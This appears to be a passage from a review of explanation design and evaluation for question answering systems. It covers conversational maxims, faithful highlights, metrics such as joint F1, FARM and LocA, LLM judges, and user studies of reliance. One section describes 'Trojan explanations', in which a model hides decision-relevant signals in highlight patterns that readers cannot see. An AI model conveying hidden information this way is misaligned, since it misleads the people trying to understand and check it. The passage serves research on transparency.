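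The message "92% confident" does not explain why the answer is Miyazaki. If the confidence is calibrated, the message could still help someone decide whether to accept the answer, even if it doesn't satisfy them as an explanation.

Van Fraassen argues in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* that simplicity and explanatory power give us reasons to use a scientific theory, but that it is absurd to think the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. Similarly, a neat reason for the answer "Jones" does not make "Jones" more likely to be right.

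### Explaining as a conversation

Hilton separated two activities that people often run together. One is working out the cause of something, which a person can do alone. The other is telling someone about it, which is a conversation and follows the rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had grouped these rules, known as maxims, under four headings. They translate easily to the film question:

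- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for. A system should not write that a page names Miyazaki if it has never retrieved the page.
- **Quantity:** say as much as the listener needs and no more. Someone who knows the novel well may need only "you asked about the film".
- **Relation:** be relevant. A paragraph on Jones's career does not help someone who wants to know who wrote the film.
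- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. "Jones wrote the original" is ambiguous, because it could mean the novel or a first draft of the script.

People explain the same event differently to different listeners. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked each of them to explain the assault to another person. Some heard that this person already knew about George's character, and others that the person knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to mention whatever they thought the listener didn't know.

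A question answering system could do the same if it kept track of what the user knows. In the early 1990s, Cawsey's EDGE program recorded what users seemed to know and how expert they were, and updated the record when they asked for clarification. The philosopher Douglas Walton added that an explainer should check whether the explanation has worked by asking the listener something new. For example, after explaining why Miyazaki is the answer, a system might ask who the answer would be if the question were about the book.

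Saying too much can do harm as well as waste time. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Some participants also got irrelevant details about him, which made them pay less attention to his study time. They predicted better grades for the David who studied 3 hours, and worse grades for the one who studied 31, than participants without the details did. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared among participants who learned that the details had been picked at random, presumably because they no longer assumed that someone had chosen them for a reason.

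Designers who print a complete reasoning trace under each answer should worry that readers may assume every line matters and give the decisive one too little weight.

### What people who search want explained

Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, asked whether people want explanations at all. They interviewed 12 people in the United States who used search engines daily but had no background in computing. Before the interviews, participants recalled their own searches for different purposes, such as finding one clear fact or getting advice.

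The participants did not always want explanations, and some struggled with the concept. They mainly questioned search results that were irrelevant or inappropriate, came from an unknown source, or ranked surprisingly high. This fits the view that people ask why when something seems abnormal. They wanted explanations most for complex or high-stakes searches, such as medical ones, and preferred short explanations that helped them improve their search. They found Google's explanations too obvious, as we would expect from Grice's maxim of quantity.

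Participants also wanted explanations when looking for products or places they would physically use or visit. This is hard to reconcile with Shekarpour and Alshargi's suggestion that nobody needs an explanation of where to find a nearby Italian restaurant. Someone asking that question still has to choose a restaurant and travel to it, and may want to know why the system listed one first.

Twelve people are far too few to show how common these needs are, and the study examined lists of search results, not direct answers. It also defined explanation very broadly, as any feature that makes a system more understandable. Even so, it gives some reason to offer explanations on request instead of attaching one to every answer. Miller likewise warns that unprompted explanations may become distracting as people get used to a system.

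### Reading intentions into a highlight

Listeners also draw conclusions about the speaker. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of two triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities. Psychologists call this social attribution.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that readers may take the words a language system highlights as a summary it made before deciding, or as its attempt to justify a decision it had already made. If the system did neither, even a faithful highlight can mislead them.

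Jacovi and Goldberg concentrate on a design with two components. A selector picks some words from the text, called the highlight, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had generally called the highlight faithful because the predictor received nothing else. But the selector processes the whole text and may already have determined the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed by its short length. The selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". The reader would then see a sensible reason for the decision and not learn about the prejudice behind it.

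A selector that followed the first-name rule would mislead readers in the same way. It would show them "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki", and they would naturally think that the system had looked for the film's writer.

A highlight can also carry information that no reader would notice. For instance, a selector might highlight the beginning of a review it classifies as positive and the end of one it classifies as negative, so that the predictor could classify the review from the highlight's position alone. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it could happen, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. On IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for random guessing. On news articles in four categories, it was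 right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors used the pattern. The experiment measured only what the highlights contain, so they rely on research about how people interpret behaviour for their argument about what readers take from the highlights.

They propose reversing the order. The model first decides from the whole text, a selector then picks words that support the decision, and the system checks that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. They call this predict-select-verify. It resembles post-rationalisation because the reason comes after the answer, but they present the words only as evidence for the decision. They also make the highlights contrastive, so that the words support one decision over another.

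This seems more honest, but the first-name program would pass the check, because it would still return "Miyazaki" if given only the words "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki". Readers could still mistake the highlight for a sign that the program had understood the question.

### Explaining an event and justifying a fact

The scope of Miller's review limits how well its findings apply to question answering. The review covers everyday explanations of why an event happened or why someone made a decision, and leaves out explanations that do not involve causes. It also distinguishes justification from explanation, but much of what question answering systems display is justification. For example, the first sentence of the passage is a reason to believe that Miyazaki wrote the film, but it did not cause him to write it.

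The main philosophical models of explanation were also never meant to cover everything people call explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that people speak of explaining the meaning of a word, explaining how to bake a pie, or explaining a decision in order to justify it.

Gregory Mayes's *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* distinguishes the two by the status of the conclusion, which is in dispute when someone gives an argument and already accepted when someone gives an explanation. Miller reports an example from Antaki and Leudar: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This sentence is an explanation to someone who already knows that the water is hot, but an argument to someone who doubts it.

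A person checking an answer does not yet accept that it is true. In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question does not arise until the people involved accept that its topic is true. Someone who doesn't yet know whether Miyazaki wrote the film needs an argument that he did, not an account of why he wrote it. The same person does accept that the system answered "Miyazaki", so they can ask why it gave that answer. That is an ordinary question about a decision, and Miller's review applies to it directly.

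A defender of the programme can reply that explanation and argument are closely mixed in practice. Antaki and Leudar found that most statements people make when they explain something back up a claim. Grice's rules also apply to arguments, because they cover conversation in general. Contrast is useful in arguments too, because the difference between the film and the novel helps just as much in arguing for Miyazaki over Jones.

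The findings about causes and probabilities apply less well to evidence. An abnormal or deliberate event may make a satisfying cause, but unusual evidence is no better than ordinary evidence. A sentence that states plainly who wrote the film is ordinary and also excellent evidence. Probability also matters more here, because the reader has to consider how likely the passage is to be right. A system that chose evidence the way people choose causes could easily choose badly.

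### Should systems copy human habits?

Miller describes some habits that we may not want to copy. In an experiment by Samland and Waldmann, participants read about an office where only administrative assistants may take pens from a cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one, and then there are none left. Participants rated the professor's action as a cause more than three times as strongly as the assistant's, apparently because they were judging blame. A system that answered "Why did the office run out of pens?" in the same way would present a moral judgement as a fact about causes.

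People tend to explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. If a question answering system learned to explain the behaviour of people or groups in the same way, it could repeat stereotypes.

Some of Miller's advice adds to the worry. Miller suggests that designers who want to generate trust should weigh simplicity, generality and fit with people's beliefs "beside or even above likelihood". Miller also says that it may be better to give a less likely but more convincing explanation to get someone to act "in some positive way". This is poor advice for question answering because the system usually can't tell which of its answers are wrong, so it would give convincing explanations for those too.

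Any explanation has to leave something out, so a designer who ignores the psychology of explanation still chooses what to include, but with less thought. Designers also don't have to copy every habit people have when they explain. Choosing what to say according to the person's foil seems harmless, because the foil comes from the person's question and not from a prejudice about causes. Anyone who knows about a bias can also try to reduce it. Lombrozo's participants relied less on simplicity when they were shown the probability of two diseases occurring together than when they had to work it out from separate figures.

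Miller also treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. He describes a study in which Kulesza and colleagues gave participants song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Participants understood the recommender best when its explanations were both sound and complete, though such explanations took more effort. Explanations that were sound but incomplete were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

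That result suggests that explanations can be too selective. Someone who wants to learn how a system works may need most of the causes, while someone with one question about one film may need only one. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people. This advice is sensible but leaves designers to find the balance.

A more basic difficulty is that most of the experiments in the review recorded which explanations people gave, chose or rated highly, not whether an explanation helped them notice a mistake. An explanation can meet the standards people seem to use and still support a wrong answer. For example, "Jones wrote it, because Jones invented the story" cites a single cause, a deliberate human act, and fits what many readers already believe, but Jones didn't write it. Since the review, Miller has proposed that systems set out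 evidence for and against several answers instead of recommending one.

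## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Most research on question answering systems scores explanations without asking anyone to read them. The usual method compares the sentences a system displays with the supporting facts that people marked in advance, as in HotpotQA:

precision = displayed sentences that people marked ÷ all displayed sentences

recall = displayed sentences that people marked ÷ all sentences that people marked

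F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. HotpotQA's public leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which multiplies the answer's precision by the explanation's precision, does the same for recall, and combines the two products with the F1 formula. Joint F1 is easy to compute and repeatable, but a high score does not guarantee that the explanation helps anyone.

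### What overlap misses

In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu give the example of a system that is asked for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. It correctly answers 900,000 km² and displays two sentences as its explanation. The first says that Ghanzi is in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, and the second gives Ghanzi's own area as 117,910 km². People had marked the first sentence and a third one, which gives the area of the Kalahari, as the correct explanation. Only one sentence is in both pairs, so precision and recall are both one half and the explanation gets an F1 of 0.5.

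That seems generous, because nobody could check the answer from those two sentences. They give only a different area, so a careful reader might even reject the correct answer. The system copies its answers from the text, so it must have used the sentence about the Kalahari's area without displaying it, which makes that sentence a silent fact. The sentence about Ghanzi's area is an unused fact because it has nothing to do with the answer.

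Overlap scores can also be too low. Suppose a system is asked who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, answers "Diana Wynne Jones", and displays the sentence about the novel. The annotators marked only the sentence about Miyazaki, so the explanation gets zero, although it is exactly what a reader needs to notice the mistake. If the system gave the same wrong answer but displayed the sentence about Miyazaki, the explanation would get a perfect F1 of 1. (Joint F1 would be zero both times, because the answer is wrong.)

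Annotators may not have marked every good explanation, even for a correct answer. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021) reports that automatic scoring underestimated models' performance by up to 36% compared with full expert judgement. The underestimate was larger for some models than others, so automatic scoring could also rank them in the wrong order.

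### A model that forgets what it does not display

Schuff, Adel and Vu tried to prevent silent facts by changing the model. They started from a 2019 model by Qi and colleagues, which predicts the answer and the supporting facts separately. Their version, called Select & Forget, works in four steps:

1. It turns the question and the passages into two sets of numbers, one for choosing sentences and one for finding the answer.
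2. It uses the first set to select the sentences that seem relevant.
3. In the second set, it replaces the numbers for every other sentence with zeros.
4. It finds the answer from what remains, and displays the selected sentences as the explanation.

Selecting the wrong sentences can lead to a wrong answer. When Select & Forget selected none of the sentences that people had marked, it gave the exact right answer only 20.6% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the older model. But it missed all the marked sentences in only 1.8% of cases.

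The forgetting may also be incomplete, because the layers that produce the numbers process all the sentences together. The numbers for a selected sentence can therefore include information from a sentence that the model later blanks out. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection also applies to this design: a selector that processes the whole text may have already determined the answer.

Schuff, Adel and Vu also built a regularised model, which keeps the older design but adds a penalty during training to tie the answer to the explanation. Oddly, they set a larger penalty for a wrong answer when its explanation differs from the annotators' (3.10) than when it matches (2.02), which does little to encourage the model to explain the answer it gave.

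### Scoring the tie between answer and explanation

Schuff, Adel and Vu proposed two scores to measure whether an explanation belongs to its answer. The scores do not need human annotations, so they can also be used on wrong answers.

The fact-removal score, FARM, is based on deleting sentences and running the model again. It uses two rates:

- c_rel is the share of answers that change when the researchers delete up to four displayed sentences, starting with those the model rated most relevant.
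- c_irr is the share of answers that change when they delete up to four sentences that the model did not display.

FARM = c_rel ÷ (1 + c_irr)

If the model relies on what it displays, the first rate should be high and the second low. The score is 77.06 ÷ 1.1639 = 66.2% for the older model and 86.05 ÷ 1.1391 = 75.5% for Select & Forget.

The answer-location score, LocA, checks whether the answer appears in the displayed sentences. *A* is the total number of answers, *I* is the number that come from inside the explanation, and *O* is the number that come from outside it:

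LocA = *I* ÷ (*A* + *O*)

The older model took 67.48% of its answers from inside its explanation and 11.55% from outside, so it scores 67.48 ÷ (100 + 11.55) = 60.5%. Select & Forget scores 71.68 ÷ (100 + 1.53) = 70.6%. The inside and outside figures don't add up to 100 because some answers come from article titles, which never count as supporting facts.

| Score | Older model | Select & Forget |
|---|---|---|
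| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 |
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 |
| FARM | 66.2 | 75.5 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 |

The leaderboard's score therefore favours the older model, while the new scores favour Select & Forget, even though its answers are worse.

The new scores have weaknesses too. Deleting sentences that Select & Forget had not selected still changed 13.9% of its answers. Either information leaked between sentences or the model made a different selection the second time, and FARM cannot distinguish between these causes. The formula also penalizes unstable models only lightly. A model whose answer changed no matter which sentences were deleted would score 50%, the same as a model whose answer changed half the time when displayed sentences were deleted and never when others were.

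Neither score penalises long explanations. A system that displayed every sentence would have nearly all its answers inside the explanation and no undisplayed sentences to delete. The first-name program would also get full marks on both for the film question by displaying the first sentence, even though that sentence does not reveal the program's rule.

### Which model helped people more?

To find out which scores better predict what helps people, Schuff, Adel and Vu ran a user study with 40 participants. Each participant saw 25 HotpotQA questions with answers and explanations from one source (the older model, Select & Forget, the regularised model, or the human annotations) and judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers discarded the 12.1% of responses where the participant already knew the answer or took under 15 seconds or over five minutes.

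People judged answers better with either new model than with the older one. The table gives the differences in percentage points of all judgements. The last row follows from the other reported figures.

| Change from the older model | Select & Forget | Regularised model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | +9.2 | +10.8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | −9.3 | −6.4 |
| Right answers rejected | +0.1 | −4.4 |

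Select & Forget's whole advantage came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. They rejected right answers about as often as before, so they had not become more suspicious of everything. They were also 4.2 seconds faster per question on average (Schuff, 2024, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*).

Joint F1 ranked the three models in the reverse of their order by correct judgements. FARM and LocA both matched the ranking by wrong answers accepted, but not the ranking by correct judgements, which put the regularised model first.

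These results are encouraging, but three models can be ranked in only six orders, so a perfect match or reversal can easily happen by chance. Only about ten people saw each model. The models also gave different answers to the same questions, and some wrong answers may have been easier to spot.

### How well do scores match people's ratings?

In a later, larger comparison, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones that they made from the annotations, for example by pairing correct answers with random sentences. Seventy-five crowd workers, five for each system, rated 25 answers each. Among other things, they rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the model had reached it.

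The researchers compared these ratings with the automatic scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. Most correlations were below 0.5. Without ties, a correlation of 0.5 means the rankings order one pair in four differently.

One of the artificial systems clearly shows the problem with joint F1. It gave random answers but displayed the sentences that people had marked, and its joint F1 was 0.02. Yet the workers gave its explanations an average of 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide whether the answer was correct, because the sentences showed that the answers were wrong. The same kind of explanation with correct answers averaged 6.2, which is not much higher.

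Some of the other contrasts are less convincing. The human annotations scored 83 out of 100 on overall usability, below several models and below a system that displayed all of the roughly 41 sentences in the articles, which scored 86. With five raters each, a gap that small means little. The researchers also point to S2G-large, which had the third-best usability rating of the real systems but a LocA of only 0.12. That LocA is probably a measurement error. S2G-large mostly gave the right answers and displayed the right sentences, and those sentences nearly always contain the answer. The follow-up looked for matching text instead of comparing positions, so a difference in formatting could have hidden the matches.

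Schuff and colleagues also found that joint F1 became less informative over time. Among systems submitted in successive 12-month periods between January 2019 and January 2022, its correlations with people's ratings fell from moderately positive to weak, and some became negative. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This is plausible because developers were competing on joint F1. But with ten systems spread over three years, each period includes only a few, and later systems may have been too similar to rank reliably with any score.

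Some researchers recommend reporting several scores without averaging them. A system would share first place unless another system beat it on at least one score and matched or beat it on the rest. This avoids arbitrary weights, but it can rank poor systems far too high. When they applied it to the human ratings, the system that gave random answers tied for first.

Free-text explanations are harder to score by overlap, because two good explanations may share few words. Schuff and colleagues cite Kayser and colleagues, who studied questions about images and found that the best of ten automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with people's ratings.

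### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask a language model to rate explanations instead of people. In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), industry practitioners said they almost always default to automated judges for evaluating open-ended text, because they need quick results and human ratings are often impractical. They also found the judges' scores hard to interpret and verify.

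Language models' ratings often agree reasonably well with people's on tasks such as judging summaries, but *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that researchers had paid little attention to whether the models can judge explanations of AI systems. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three automated judges with a user study and found no statistically significant correlation between their ratings and people's. Two of the judges agreed closely about which explanations were trustworthy (a correlation of 0.86), while the third had almost no correlation with either. So agreement between two automated judges is not good evidence that people would agree with them.

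*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used five tasks to test explanations of forecasts that had earned high quality ratings, and concluded that an explanation can be high in quality without being useful. However, language models took the place of people in those tasks too.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by whether they involve people and how realistic the task is.

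In an application-grounded evaluation, the system's intended users do their real work with it. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors should use it to diagnose patients, and the researchers should check whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with human-written ones. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but it is slow and expensive.

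A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that ordinary volunteers can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will output, or say how the input would have to change to change the output. Prediction tests understanding more directly than choosing does. For example, researchers could show volunteers the first-name program's explanation and ask what the program would answer if the passage mentioned the novelist first. Anyone who thought the program had looked for the film's writer would predict the wrong answer.

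A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as F1, FARM or LocA, instead of human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, though they may also suit immature methods or cases where such experiments would be unethical. HotpotQA's leaderboard adopted joint F1 without that validation.

Their main advice is that the evidence should match the claim. A higher F1 score supports the claim that a system picks sentences more like annotators do. A developer who claims that the system's explanations help readers needs an experiment with readers, and one who claims that they help doctors needs an experiment preferably done with doctors.

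Asking people whether an explanation helped them is not enough, because they can be wrong. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants trusted one of two decision aids more and rated it more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. Someone may distrust a system and still follow its advice because they have no alternative.

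### Measuring what people do

Researchers can measure reliance by showing people a series of answers and recording which ones they accept. Every judgement falls into one of four groups:

| | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | *a* | *c* |
| Person rejects | *b* | *d* |

The main behavioural measures all come from these counts:

- error-detection accuracy = (*a* + *d*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of all judgements that are correct
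- agreement when the system is right = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)
- agreement when the system is wrong = *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*), which measures overreliance
- false trust = *c* ÷ (*a* + *c*), the share of accepted answers that are wrong

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines false trust as the proportion of the answers a person accepted that were wrong. It is easy to confuse with agreement when the system is wrong, which also counts accepted wrong answers but divides them by all the answers the system got wrong.

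Each measure can mislead when reported alone. Suppose three people judge 100 answers from a system, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Ada accepts all of them. Ben checks the explanations and rejects most of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. Cleo accepts only the eight answers she finds obvious.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 60 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
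| Error-detection accuracy | 80% | 76% | 28% |
| Agreement when the system is right | 100% | 75% | 10% |
| Agreement when the system is wrong | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| False trust | 20% | 6% | 0% |

Ada has the highest accuracy without detecting any errors, because the system is usually right. She also scores best on agreement when the system is right. Cleo scores best on false trust and on agreement when the system is wrong, although she rejects 72 correct answers. Palod and colleagues similarly warn that someone who judged every answer wrong would have the lowest false trust. Strictly, that person's false trust would be undefined, because they accepted no answers.

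Researchers can keep Ada from scoring well by making half the answers wrong, as Palod and colleagues did. If all three people kept the same habits, Ada's accuracy would fall to 50% and Ben's would be about 78%. Ben's false trust would rise from 6% to 21%, although he would be no worse at spotting mistakes. False trust depends on how often the system is right, so a figure measured in an experiment does not apply to a product with a different error rate. People may also behave differently with a system that is wrong half the time.

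People can also behave differently but have the same accuracy. Palod and colleagues found that two kinds of explanation led to equal accuracy, but people accepted more of the right answers with one and rejected more of the wrong answers with the other. Overestimation, which Schuff, Adel and Vu also measured, has a similar problem. It is the share of answers that people accept minus the share that are right. If 80 out of 100 answers were right, someone who accepted 60 of those and all 20 wrong ones would have an overestimation of zero.

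Reporting both agreement rates avoids most of these problems, because together they show how differently a person treats right and wrong answers. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies report the two components separately, but others add them together, take their ratio, or only check whether people do better with the system than alone. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that researchers had not settled on a common set of measures.

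Even with both rates, researchers cannot tell whether the explanation made the difference. Ben might have caught the same mistakes from his own knowledge, so a study also needs people who see the answers without explanations. Agreement with the system doesn't prove influence either, because a person may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers can separate the two by asking people for their own answer before showing them the system's, as 20 of the 22 studies did in some form. But few people work out their own answer before consulting a question answering system, and doing so may make them more critical of what it returns.

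Finally, none of these measures accounts for how much each kind of mistake matters. Ada accepts 20 wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, while Ben accepts four wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones, so Ben does better than Ada only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.25 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Cleo does better than Ben only if it is more than 13 times as bad, which might be true for a question about a drug dose but not for one about who wrote a film.

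## Does showing the source passage help people spot wrong answers?

Before chat assistants, question answering systems mostly returned a short answer, sometimes with the text it came from. Between 2018 and 2020, several teams tested whether this text or other explanations helped people decide which answers to accept. Their results differ a good deal, partly because they compared the explanations with different baselines.

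### Highlighting the evidence in a passage

Lamm and colleagues tested QED, their format for linking phrases in a question to phrases in the sentence that answers it. They used 100 answers to questions from Natural Questions, half of them wrong. The wrong answers were real mistakes by a question answering model. The right ones were answers that the same model had not given because its confidence scores for them were too low, which kept the task from being too easy.

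The 354 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, judged about 40 answers each. Everyone saw the question and the passage with the answer highlighted. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the answer's sentence highlighted, and a third saw the QED links as well.

| Highlighted in the passage | All answers judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
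|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 67.5% | 90.4% | 44.6% |
| Answer and sentence | 69.7% | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| Answer, sentence and QED links | 70.2% | 90.6% | 49.7% |

(The 44.6% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Nearly all of QED's advantage came from wrong answers, which people rejected about five percentage points more often. After allowing for differences between participants and between questions, Lamm and colleagues found that this gain was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The evidence that highlighting the sentence alone helped was weaker (p = 0.08). In the same analysis, they found that QED made people slightly worse at recognising right answers, although the raw percentages barely differ.

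The improvement is real but small. Even with QED, people accepted half of the wrong answers. The researchers had told them that the system was wrong about half the time, yet every group marked more than 70% of the answers as correct.

All three groups had the passage, so the experiment measured the effect of highlighting, not of showing the passage. The explanations were also better than a real system's would have been, because Lamm and colleagues made them by hand to imitate a system that reasons in QED steps. When their own model found the answer and the links together, its links matched the annotators' with an F1 of only 62.4. Someone using that model would often see a wrong or missing link beside a right answer, and might reject the answer.

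### Hearing the evidence and reading it

Many people ask questions through voice assistants, which can't highlight text. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) therefore compared spoken explanations with on-screen ones in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They hired 525 people online and divided them into seven groups of 75. Each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong, from a system that searched Wikipedia. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, while rejecting an answer didn't affect their pay. The rules forbade looking anything up.

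One group heard only the answer. A second also heard the system's calibrated confidence, for example that it was 41% confident that the series *Marco Polo* had two seasons. The other five groups got the answer, the confidence, the title of a Wikipedia article and one of three kinds of evidence: the sentence containing the answer, the whole paragraph around it, or a one-sentence summary written by the researchers.

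| What people got | Accuracy | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, spoken | 57.2% | 10.2 seconds |
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1% | 9.4 seconds |
| With paragraph, spoken | 70.4% | 44.9 seconds |
| With summary, spoken | 71.3% | 24.4 seconds |
| With sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 24.3 seconds |
| With sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 10.4 seconds |
| With paragraph, on screen | 77.6% | 16.1 seconds |

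Showing the confidence figure alone improved accuracy by 11 points and took people no extra time. That makes it a hard baseline to beat, and an experiment that leaves it out can easily make an explanation look more useful than it is. The spoken sentence added another 7.5 points. The spoken paragraph and the summary did not do significantly better than confidence alone.

People who read the paragraph were seven points more accurate than people who heard the same text. Listeners had to hear 30 to 40 seconds of speech and couldn't skip ahead or go back to a phrase, as readers could. Nearly 65% of listeners thought the responses were too long, while over 85% of readers thought they were the right length. The summary took no longer to hear than the sentence but contained more facts, which González and colleagues think may have overloaded people's working memory.

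The evidence helped people reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones. People accepted 40% of the wrong answers with confidence alone, 34% with the spoken sentence, 32% with the sentence on screen and 30% with the paragraph on screen. Since half the answers were wrong, the figures imply that people accepted about 76% of the right answers with confidence alone and about 85% with either the spoken sentence or the paragraph on screen.

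The comparison has two weaknesses. No group saw the answer and confidence on a screen without evidence, so we can't tell how much of the on-screen groups' advantage over the confidence group came from the evidence and how much from reading instead of listening. The researchers also removed questions for which the system had found the right answer in an irrelevant passage. That made the evidence more dependable than it would be in everyday use, where a poor passage could lead people to reject a right answer.

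### What misled people

A member of the team sorted the questions that had misled people. Between 60% and 65% of the errors involved an explanation that sounded plausible but did not answer the question. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence about his birth name, nationality and religious order. Many people accepted the answer, even though the sentence had nothing to do with adoption and the system was only 37% confident.

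In another 30% to 35% of the errors, the question and the evidence shared wording. For example, the system answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams. The cited evidence was that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. The right answer was in that sentence, but people seem to have stopped reading after the first half.

In the remaining 3% to 5%, people relied on what they already believed. For example, the system answered "femur" when asked where in the body the longest bone is. People who knew that the femur is the longest bone accepted this answer, even though it gives the bone's name instead of its location.

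About 50 questions caused most of the errors in each group, and roughly 40 of these were the same across groups. This suggests that the errors depended more on the particular pairing of question and passage than on how the system presented them.

People's own ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. In every group given confidence or evidence, at least 80% of participants said the responses had helped them decide. The ratings differed little between these groups, except that the paragraph on screen reached nearly 90%. The spoken sentence was rated about the same as the confidence figure, even though the spoken sentence made people considerably more accurate. Half of those who heard only the answer also found it helpful.

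### Experts and novices at a trivia game

People who know a subject may use evidence differently from people who don't. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, studied this with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players see or hear each question one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points if they are right and losing five if they are wrong, so they have to balance speed against accuracy.

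Each player had a computer teammate that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for text similar to the question. It could show its guesses in three ways:

- **Guesses:** its ten best answers, each with a score.
- **Evidence:** extracts from the texts that most resembled the question.
- **Highlights:** the words in the question that had matched those texts.

The researchers randomly chose a combination of displays for each question, so they could compare each player's performance with and without each display. They analyzed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

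Experts' accuracy improved most with highlights, and novices' with evidence. Seeing both together helped experts further, but not novices. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that people have to look away from a question that is still being revealed to read the evidence, and that experts know when they can safely do so.

In one question, the clues described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. The evidence mentioned Thoreau's refusal, and all three experts who saw it correctly answered *Civil Disobedience* before the question was half over. No expert without it answered correctly until 72% of the way through. Evidence could also lead people to reject a right answer. Another question mentioned a book whose preface was written by someone other than its author. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed an extract with the words "was not actually by him", referring to the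 preface. This matched the clue, but three experts rejected the guess.

Novices trusted the computer too much. They waited much longer than experts before answering without help, but answered about as early as experts with it, even though they were less accurate. Experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions. But the experts were competing against each other for the fastest right answer, while the novices played alone for pay, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

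### Explanations of law-school admission questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported a less encouraging result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They pointed out that in many earlier studies the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so an explanation could improve people's accuracy simply by persuading them to agree with the AI. To rule this out, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

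One task used 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests reasoning. The AI answered 65% of them correctly, and people working alone had scored 67% in a pilot. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw a written argument of up to two sentences for its recommendation, with about 100 people in each group. One of the researchers condensed the book's explanations to make the arguments for right answers, and the researchers wrote arguments in the same style for wrong ones.

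People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored about 20% higher, in relative terms, than people without help. Adding the argument made no significant difference overall. It made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

This was a harsh test, since someone deliberately made the arguments for wrong answers as polished as those for right ones. It also depends on only seven questions that the AI got wrong. But a language model can argue for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one, so the test is more relevant now than it was in 2020.

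The same team got a different result when people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the words that most influenced it highlighted did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on this task for themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

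### Does the evidence have to be new?

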